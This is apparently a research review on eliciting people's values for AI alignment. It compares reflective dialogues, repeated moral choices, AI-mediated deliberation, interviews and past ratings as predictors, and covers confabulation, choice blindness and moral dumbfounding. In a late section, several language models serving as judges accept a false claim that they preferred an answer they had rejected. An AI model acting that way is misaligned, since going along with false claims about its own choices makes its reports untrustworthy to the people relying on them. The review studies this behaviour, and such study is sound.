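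The researchers compared IRDA with a version that collected explanations of examples but left out the reflective exchange. They also trained small neural networks on labels alone, using either 30 labels from one person or the pooled labels of everyone in the study. For the first study, the table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%.

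| | "Respectful" behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection added 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second, but the second study had nine people, so its gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

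Whether the dialogue did better than networks trained on labels depended on how much participants agreed. One person judged respect only by whether the character stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each considered seven features. Because standards differed so much, a network trained on the participants' pooled labels did no better than guessing. Participants agreed more in the driving study, where eight of the nine wanted to minimise casualties and eight wanted to take traffic rules into account. Networks trained on labels did better than the dialogue in that study.

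IRDA needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, but it took longer than labelling in both. The average dialogue about respect took 16 minutes, while labelling 50 recordings took less than 14. At that rate, a participant could have supplied the 30 labels for a personal network in about 8 minutes. The extra time was worthwhile for respect but not for driving, where the dialogue predicted less well than labelling.

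Reflection may have improved accuracy because the dialogue gave the model a fuller account of standards participants already had, or because participants adopted features the model suggested and then used them to label the test cases, which they did after the dialogue. Only 7 of the 21 people in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the second went back to reconsider their first judgements, which suggests that the gain came more from clearer explanations than from people changing their minds. But in interviews afterwards, several people in the first study said they had rethought what respect meant after reading the system's suggestions.

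No group labelled the cases without a dialogue first, so the studies can't show how much the dialogue changed people's labels. The participants were also few and similar, all recruited at one university and aged 18 to 39. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper appeared, though their earlier account, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), lists GPT-4 Turbo as the model that guessed the user's criteria. A newer model might generate better questions. It might also infer more from the original explanations, so reflection would add less.

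### Asking the same question again

An answer that changes after an interview might have changed without one. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often answers change without an interview by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six questions in every session, varying the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

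The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people. When almost everyone favoured the same patient, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three questions that divided the group, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time and each answer is independent, any two of their answers to the same question will conflict with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. A developer who collects only one answer per question from each person would not see these conflicts.

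When participants departed from their usual choice, many were probably facing a close call, since departures were more common when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Haste does not seem to be the cause. On one of the divisive questions, participants averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of two different people. When the researchers simulated someone who always followed the same rule, agreement was still only 89%, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule exactly.

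Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers then estimated which features each person relied on in each session. They placed 196 participants in two groups that tended to rely on fewer features over time. Another 153 kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave them. For these 153, a model trained on their own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group.

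Relying on fewer features can mean that a person has worked out what matters to them, or that they are tired and have stopped reading the whole description. A developer should use the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but the choices may look identical in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and they call for data about people's reasoning. Asking people why they now use fewer features could help, provided that those who are tired say so.

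### What twenty interviews added

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same kind of decision. Participants discussed which details about a patient should count, then explained their choice in each of three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from questions that had produced unstable answers in Boerstler and colleagues' study.

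Many preference models add up weighted features, which makes the step from one child to two count as much as the step from none to one. Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit this pattern. One person considered only whether a patient had any dependents, because they did not know how to weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, after the interviewer told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two thought children mattered only if the children or the patient were young. A developer could build such rules into a model, but would first have to know that people use them.

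Participants also gave different reasons for considering waiting time. Some took a long wait as a sign that the patient needed a kidney urgently. Others thought of how long the patient had suffered, or believed that people should take their turn. Someone concerned about suffering and someone who believed in taking turns could give identical comparison labels, but if a new treatment made dialysis painless, only the first would care less about waiting time.

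In one pair, a patient with a dependent would gain 10 years of life from the transplant and another with no dependents would gain 20. One participant chose the second patient for the extra years. Another chose the first patient but added that they "wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". A third thought the advantages cancelled out and decided by time on the waiting list. Labels would record the three choices but not the second participant's doubt or the third's view that the advantages cancelled out.

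In the interviews, many participants thought that giving each feature a weight best described their approach, but they could say only which features mattered more, not the exact weights. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Anyone trying to predict their choices from the interviews would still have needed to watch them choose.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasoning. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then began to treat it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This looks like the reconsideration Rawls had in mind, in which a particular case prompts someone to revise a general view. But Keswani and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so the new views may not have lasted.

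### Reflecting in groups

People can also reflect together. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for moderated discussions, and survey them again. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn report on a poll in which more than 500 registered American voters discussed five national issues over a long weekend. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Compared with this group, the participants' views on policy became much less polarised.

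The control group makes it unlikely that the news or the repeated questions caused the change. It can't show which part of the weekend was responsible, or whether participants' new views were better than their old ones. The two groups still differed in how they intended to vote when the researchers surveyed them about a year later, so the weekend had at least some lasting effect.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a faster procedure that uses an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants in groups of about five each wrote a short opinion, without speaking to each other, and a language model drafted many possible group statements. A reward model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used those predictions to select the best ones. Members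 then ranked the selected statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the machine used to draft a revised version.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a trained human mediator 56% of the time. They also preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time. People might favour a revision simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers showed another 245 participants revisions made with and without their criticisms. The groups gave higher rankings to the revisions that used the criticisms, so the criticisms contributed something useful that the original opinions lacked.

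The process also brought members' positions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change, so seeing other people's views was not enough to produce the effect. However, these participants did not hold a free discussion, which means the comparison doesn't show that the AI mediator works better than conversation. The AI may not have been essential, since positions converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

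The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony, so any new information came from other participants or the machine's statements. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements explained the shifts. But they surveyed people immediately before and after the sessions, so they couldn't tell how long the new positions lasted.

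Critics have objected to training a mediator to seek endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's 2025 argument that Habermas did not want people to steer deliberation towards consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Palomo Hernández argued the same year that choosing the training data, target and voting method commits the designer to a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection about consensus. They noted that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it.

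In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that maximising endorsement in much larger groups could produce bland statements. They suggest letting participants see and correct the machine's predictions of their rankings. That would help with errors in representing people's views, but it would not show whether a participant who changed position had good reason to.

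### Change or improvement?

Suppose someone gives the kidney to a parent, discusses the case the next day, and then gives it to the patient who has waited longer. They may have found a reason that matters more to them. They may also have picked up an argument the interviewer mentioned, or changed their answer on a close decision, as people in the kidney studies did without any interview. Some evidence even suggests that explaining a choice can make it worse.

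Asking people again a week later would reveal some of these differences. If reflection helps people settle close calls, those who have reflected should contradict themselves less often than those who have not. But stable answers are not enough to show that reflection helped, because a crude rule such as "always choose the parent" also produces them. As Rawls's method suggests, the interviewer can also show people cases in which their rule gives a result they might reject, and see whether they keep the rule.

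In a delayed endorsement test, people would choose between their old and new answers a month after the interview. The researcher would show them both answers, with the reasons for each, without saying which came first. People asked straight away might defend the newer answer to appear consistent, but after a month they may not remember which it was. If they chose the newer answer only about half the time, there would be little reason to prefer it.

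Researchers can also test whether the result depends on where reflection starts. They could randomly assign people to hear either the case for parents or the case for long-waiting patients first, then have everyone consider both. Suppose 70% of the first group and 40% of the second initially favour the parent. If the figures move to 56% and 54%, the starting point no longer makes much difference. If they move to 80% and 30%, reflection has strengthened the effect of the case people heard first. Convergence in this test differs from convergence within a Habermas Machine group, where members may move towards each other because they have all read the same statement. But an AI interviewer with a consistent slant could still push both groups towards the same answer, so the researchers would need to vary the interviewer as well.

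The kidney studies already provide most of what such an experiment needs. Researchers could ask the divisive questions in several sessions, interview a randomly chosen half of the participants midway, and keep asking everyone for another month. The answers of participants who weren't interviewed would show how much answers drift without an interview.

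## Do stated reasons predict a person's choices better than earlier choices do?

Researchers can also test stated reasons by holding back some of a person's choices and trying to predict them, once from what the person said and once from choices the person had already made. The comparison is fairest when the same people provide both kinds of information with about the same effort, and both predictions concern the same questions. Few experiments come close to this. In those few, stated reasons do not generally predict better than earlier choices, although using both together sometimes predicts best.

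### Five minutes of questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their decisions. The 388 participants decided which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked one group open-ended questions, asked another yes-or-no questions, and gave a third invented examples to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For the article decisions, two more groups spent the five minutes labelling real news stories.

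GPT-4 then read what each person had supplied and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each test case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

For the articles, open-ended questions predicted people's choices significantly better than either kind of labelling. A person can label only a few stories in five minutes, but someone who describes the forums they visit reveals an interest in many topics at once. However, the labelled stories came from a Microsoft news collection and the test articles came from other newspapers and magazines, which may have put labelling at a disadvantage. Each method also had a separate group of 20 to 30 participants, so no one both labelled stories and answered open-ended questions.

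On the bread question, none of GPT-4's methods was significantly better than a written paragraph. For the email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One participant, without thinking of universities, wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

### Interviews and survey answers from the same people

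For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues collected interviews and survey answers from the same 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and views on social issues. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with another player.

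In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant, using different information each time. The table shows its accuracy on 150 survey questions and its average error in the games, where choices run from 0 to 1.

| What the model saw | Survey accuracy | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.27 |
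| The interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| For comparison: the person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored 59.3% on the survey, so the demographic details and the short paragraph added almost nothing. The interview and the survey answers were equally accurate, and the two together were more accurate than either alone. Interviews were more useful for questions about work, religion and well-being, and survey answers for questions about attitudes. A short interview might have been nearly as good, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

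In the games, predictions based on each description of a person had about the same error as predicting the average choice (0.28). Repeating the person's own choice from two weeks away would have given an error of 0.21. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the same games, but it suggests that earlier choices carried information about behaviour that the interviews and survey answers did not.

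### An hour of talk and 25 dilemmas

The survey mostly asked what participants think and how they live. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested whether an interview predicts what people would do when values conflict. An AI interviewer asked 46 adults ten questions about their lives and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict those answers from the interview transcripts.

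Predictions based on the interviews were right 40.0% of the time. Predictions made with no information about the person were right 39.2% of the time, and always choosing the other participants' most common answer would have been right 40.7% of the time. The study was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points from the interviews. It did not test predictions from earlier dilemmas, so although these interviews predicted poorly, it does not show whether earlier choices would have predicted better.

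To find out why, the researchers had another language model examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the participant's answer over the alternatives. People had described their fears, loyalties and ways of coping, but seldom how they would settle the conflict in the dilemma. In a second check, the model looked for relevant evidence without seeing any answers. It found some for 52% of the 782 participant-dilemma pairs, but only nine pairs had an explicit statement about that kind of situation. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured matched the participant's answer 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched 48% of the time.

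The follow-ups raised the model's accuracy at guessing a participant's self-reported personality type from 33% to 54%, but did not improve its predictions of the participant's choices in the dilemmas.

### Forty comparisons about heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare systems for allocating donor hearts, rather than to choose between patients as in the kidney studies. Participants saw six figures for each system's overall results, including the years of life gained per donor, the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list, and how far hearts travel.

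The researchers assumed that each person scores a system by a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆,

where each x is one of the six results on a scale from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. When a participant prefers system A to system B, the program rules out weights that would put B clearly ahead. It then picks a new pair that will narrow down the remaining weights. Only five weights are free to vary, since the sixth follows from the rest, and participants needed about 40 comparisons on average.

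For example, the average participant gave years of life a weight of 0.37 and the share of patients who get a transplant within a year a weight of 0.12. If option A is better by 0.2 on the first and option B is better by 0.3 on the second, A gains 0.074 and B gains 0.036, so the model predicts A by only 0.038.

Each participant then answered ten new comparisons, and the weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. In most of the errors, the model scored the two systems within 0.1 of each other. If those are not counted as errors, accuracy rises to 91.2%.

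Half of the participants had also written explanations for some of their choices. For these 13 people, the learned weights predicted 82.3% of choices correctly. Language models that read the same people's choices and explanations predicted 64.6% to 73.1% correctly. Models that also saw the learned weights reached 79.2% at best. That is four fewer correct predictions out of 130 than the weights alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

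The result favours the simple model, but the explanations may still have been informative. The language models had to work out a person's priorities from dozens of numerical comparisons as well as the text, and they may have been bad at the numerical part. Comparing their predictions from the choices with and without the explanations would show whether the explanations helped. The task also suited the simple model's weighted sum, because participants saw the same six figures every time and had little room for reasons that the formula left out.

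### Turning past ratings into words

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares past ratings with written descriptions of people's values. A language model read some of a person's ratings, such as whether certain comments were toxic, and wrote a short value profile, which might mention a high tolerance for offensive language or a sensitivity to potential harm. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from the profile, the original ratings, or demographic details.

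The researchers measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions:

information = average penalty without it − average penalty with it.

As in reward model training, the model's penalty is higher when it assigned a lower probability to the person's actual rating. Suppose the average penalty is 0.90 with no information about the person, 0.70 with their past ratings and 0.75 with a profile. The ratings lower the penalty by 0.20 and the profile lowers it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the information the ratings provided.

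On the four largest data sets, profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in past ratings. Past ratings were the most informative, followed by profiles and then demographic details. The exception was a survey of American opinion, where demographic details were more informative than profiles because political affiliation was so predictive.

This experiment measures how much information is lost when a model turns choices into words. Nobody was asked to state a reason, so it can't show what people's own reasons would have added. Sorensen and colleagues note that ratings, like comparison labels, can be explained by several values. They suggest letting people correct their profiles, which could add information that the ratings lack.

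The accuracy lost by summarising varies. When Park and colleagues reduced the interviews to bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. But *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that in another data set, a summary of people's survey answers predicted less well than the full record.

### Asking what and asking why

None of these experiments varies only whether people are asked for their preference or for the reasoning behind it. The closest evidence, from Li and colleagues' study, is mixed. Open-ended questions worked particularly well for articles, but yes-or-no questions did better than a written paragraph on all three subjects.

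Su and colleagues asked 26 of their participants the same four extra questions, on topics such as a forced compromise or a time they broke one of their own rules. Predictions using these answers were 39.4% accurate, compared with 40.2% for predictions using follow-ups tailored to each person. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) describes a similar test in which an AI interviewed one group and a separate group answered a fixed questionnaire. According to Su and colleagues, the interviews did not make predictions more accurate. The models imitating the participants also reasoned more deliberately than the participants did, so a model may misjudge people who decide quickly even when it has good information about them.

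Su and colleagues recommend asking about past behaviour in situations that closely resemble the decision to be predicted. That might work better than asking about someone's life in general, but asking what a person did in a similar dilemma is partly asking for an earlier choice.

### When reasons should help

Stated reasons should help most when there are few earlier choices to learn from, because a rule such as "waiting time matters only after five years" covers many cases rather than one. They should also help in unfamiliar situations and in rare but serious cases that a sample of choices is unlikely to include. Earlier choices should do better when people have made many consistent choices of the same kind, or when they know what they like but can't describe it.

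The results mostly fit the expectation that stated reasons help more when there are few earlier choices to learn from. Five minutes of open questions predicted choices better than five minutes of labelling, and the reflective dialogue about respect did better than a network trained on 30 of a person's labels. After 40 well-chosen comparisons on six fixed criteria, explanations did not visibly improve predictions. The number of choices needed depends on what is being measured. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) puts the number at 107 per person for estimating how often someone's decisions in everyday scenarios express each of ten broad values.

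The results are less encouraging for unfamiliar situations. Su and colleagues gave participants dilemmas that were new to them, and interviewing them for an hour didn't help predict their choices. A reason can guide a new decision only if it bears on the conflict in that decision, and participants had rarely given reasons that specific.

People could explain which articles interested them, but some misdescribed their own rule for email addresses, even though such a rule seems easier to put into words. This may be because people know their own interests well but don't think of the exceptions to a rule about addresses until they see one.

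The expectation about rare cases remains untested, and average accuracy is a poor way to test it. If a serious case comes up once in every hundred decisions, ten test questions have about a 90% chance of missing it. Getting every such case right rather than wrong would raise average accuracy by only one percentage point.

### When the choices are wrong

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a professor whose AI assistant answers emails while she is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The professor has refused such requests before, so the assistant refuses this one. But she would have granted it, because in a case this serious she cares more about the student than about the rule. Relying on her earlier choices led the assistant to the wrong decision, even though it would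 have looked accurate if tested on her past replies.

Scoring predictions against choices also rewards a model for copying people's mistakes. Suppose a person makes 100 test choices, and in 10 of them the length of an answer sways them towards one they would reject on reflection. A model trained on the person's earlier choices can learn the same bias and predict all 100 correctly. A model that follows the person's considered reasons perfectly predicts only 90, so the test ranks the worse model first. CoVal's criteria matched a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and some of the mismatches may have been choices that the participants would have revised.

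In most of the errors that Su and colleagues examined, the interview contained no reason to prefer another answer, so the wrong prediction can't be treated as a correction of the participant's choice. The participant who accepted the ".edu" address probably made the right choice but stated the wrong rule.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often compare the accuracy of predictions with how well people match their own earlier answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, predictions were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered again. Repeating questions both within and between sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did with six kidney cases, helps separate momentary slips from changes over several days. Neither method detects a stable bias, such as always picking the longer answer.

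### Measures that avoid the circle

The most direct solution is to look only at cases where the two signals disagree. Researchers would show the person both recommendations without saying where each came from and ask which one they endorse, as in the delayed endorsement test. The professor would side with her reasons, and the participant with the ".edu" address would presumably side with the choice. Counting these answers would show how often each signal corrects the other. Researchers should deliberately include serious cases, since a random sample would contain few.

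People can also judge how well a description of their values fits them. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values without knowing the source of either. One was based on a standard values questionnaire, and the other on what a language model inferred from their casual chats. Three quarters thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. This method doesn't use choices as the standard, but even an accurate description may be too general to determine a particular decision, as the dilemmas showed.

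A questionnaire can't serve as the only standard either. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) say they are not trying to predict choices. They used a 57-item questionnaire to measure how much people care about 19 values, and told a model which two mattered most for the question at hand. The model's advice reflected people's priorities better than when they gave it the whole profile. But the researchers took those priorities from the same questionnaire, so any mistake in it would count as correct, just as mistakes in people's choices do when choices are the standard.

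Hegemann and colleagues' scale measures whether users think a system understands what matters to them and acts accordingly. They developed its 13 items with 607 people and checked them with another 259. The scale can detect problems that accuracy measures miss, such as the professor's dismay at the refusal. However, it measures how aligned a system appears to its user, so a flattering system might score well.

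Judging a method by its results can also help, provided the standard is independent of the method. Zilberstein and colleagues used the average of their participants' weights to design a new policy for allocating hearts, but they scored it with the same weights, so the test was not independent. The new policy scored 0.441 and the current American policy scored 0.308. In simulation, the new policy also raised the years of life gained per donor from 4.5 to 10.1 and the average distance a heart travelled from 610 miles to 731. Researchers could show those figures, without naming the policies, to people who had no part in setting the weights and ask which results they prefer.

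## Are the reasons people give the ones that moved them?

A stated reason can predict someone's choices without having caused them. If a rater always prefers the longer answer and always says it is "more thorough", the explanation predicts the choices well, even if only the length mattered. Psychologists measure how often people get their own reasons wrong by controlling what influences a choice and then asking the person what influenced it.

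### Stockings, detergent and an unfriendly teacher

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report several such experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality and then explained why. They favoured the rightmost pair, but none of them mentioned its position. When the researchers asked directly, almost all of them denied that position had affected them.

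In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of a related answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Almost none mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still recall most of them.

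People also confused cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating. They said that disliking these features had lowered their opinion of him, but his coldness had made the features seem worse.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people usually explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing their own thinking. Their evidence is that people who only read about an experiment named much the same influences as those who took part. On this account, people should identify the real cause when it is noticeable and plausible, but miss it otherwise. A rater who says they rejected an answer because it was insulting is probably right. One swayed by the order of the answers is unlikely to say so, though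 reversing the order would reveal the bias.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge some of the experiments' weaknesses. They looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they predicted the influences no better than their participants did. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Some of the students were probably right about their reasons. If 20% gave the related answer after learning the word pairs and 10% did so without them, about half of those who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected.

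K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Protocol Analysis* (1984) that people can report reliably on what they are attending to while they do a task, and that thinking aloud barely changes how they do it. People's later explanations of why they did something are less reliable because they depend on memory and inference. Most annotators' comments are explanations of this kind. Recording annotators thinking aloud as they read the two answers might give better evidence of their reasons, but it would still miss any influence they never noticed.

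### Defending a choice one did not make

In the experiments above, researchers could show that a group had misreported its reasons, but not which members had. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who did. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice.

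When the face they had chosen was swapped for the other, participants noticed immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Counting those who later said they had been suspicious raised the figure to no more than 26%. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

Some participants justified their choice by a feature that only the substituted face had, which can't have been the reason for their original choice. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real and substituted choices, so a confident, detailed reason is no more likely to be the real one.

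Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may also make up most of their reasons for real choices. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the experimenter misled participants about which photograph they had chosen. Someone who trusts the experimenter will naturally look for reasons in the photograph they have been given, whereas most annotators explain a choice they really made.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came off the form and exposed reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. Participants then read out and explained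 some of their answers, including their answers to two of the reversed statements.

Participants corrected slightly fewer than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Three independent raters judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Few of the undetected reversals involved near-neutral opinions, since they moved a person's answer an average of 4.4 points along the scale. Even when people had given the most extreme rating, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing them, although politically active people noticed reversed statements about current issues more often than reversed general principles.

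These results weaken some of the evidence for values cards. When participants in the moral graph trial approved a card written by a chatbot, or said that a merged card represented them well, developers took this as a sign that the card was accurate. But people in the park accepted summaries that contradicted what they had written minutes earlier. Small errors in a card should be even harder to notice.

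Accepting a false record can also change what people want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated choice blindness in many domains and that people sometimes like the substituted option more afterwards. Wu cites an experiment in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

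### Swapped answers in AI feedback

Wu's own experiment used the kind of comparisons that developers collect to train AI systems. Fifty annotators each judged 20 pairs of answers. For four of these pairs, the page asking for a reason presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Thirty-nine annotators missed all four swaps. The table shows what all 50 wrote in the 200 swapped cases.

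| What the explanation contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Details that fit the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Details that fit the substituted answer | 21.0% |
| Only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
| An objection that this was not their choice | 9.0% |

One annotator had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. When the annotator was shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, they called it "specific and accurate".

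The swaps came after the click, so in a real project the label would have been correct and the explanation wrong. But the results are worrying for labels too, because annotators who don't notice that their answer was swapped may not have had much of a preference, and they would probably not notice if they clicked the wrong button.

Written reasons could help catch such errors. If a software error reversed a label, only 9% of these annotators would have objected, but another 34.5% gave a reason that fitted their original choice better. A developer who checked explanations against labels might find over 40% of the reversals. This estimate is optimistic because the reviewers who matched explanations to answers could compare both answers, and a reason that fits one answer better isn't always proof of an error. Language models did most of the sorting, although Wu reports a manual check. The page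 also showed only one answer, while professional annotation tools often keep both visible, which should make swaps easier to spot.

Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the problem. Wu told 15 language models, in a friendly tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In a further test, the models first gave their choice without any reasoning. Four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. These four had apparently been checking the claim against their written reasons, which was useful even if those reasons didn't explain their choices.

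### Having no reason to give

People sometimes hold firmly to a moral judgement they can't justify, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed 31 students about situations designed to provoke this. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, these included stories about incest and cannibalism, and requests to drink juice that had contained a sterilised cockroach and to sign away one's soul.

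In the best-known story, two adult siblings sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students objected that this would cause harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled out harm. Approval rose only from 20% at first to 32% by the end. Many students said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew it was. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) used such reactions to argue that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

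Hall and colleagues think their results are hard to reconcile with this theory. If a feeling of right or wrong settled people's moral judgements, a reversed statement should have felt wrong when they read it aloud, and more of them should have noticed the change.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that students had reasons but stopped giving them because of the interview. They first asked 24 students how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer. The average answer was 25 out of 100. Most students seem not to have accepted that the act was harmless.

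Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, 17 of the 21 dropped at least one of their reasons. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. But when asked what they actually believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences for the siblings or people close to them. Most of those who had to explain the contradiction said they had felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

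An interviewer who challenges people's reasons, as a reflective interview might, can lead them to withdraw objections they still hold. This differs from confabulation because these people had a reason, but the interview left it out. Asking them privately afterwards which withdrawn reasons they still believe would catch some of these cases.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted students as dumbfounded only if they accepted that the act was harmless, believed that only harm makes breaking a moral norm wrong, and still disapproved of the act without being able to resolve the contradiction. Only 1 of 53 students qualified. The test is strict, since anyone who thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself counted as having a reason. Defenders of dumbfounding could reply that such a reason only restates the judgement.

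More recent studies also suggest that dumbfounding occurs. *Just wrong?* (2023) reports it in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The paper also cites earlier tests in which people's beliefs about harm did not fully explain dumbfounding. How common it is depends largely on what counts as a reason.

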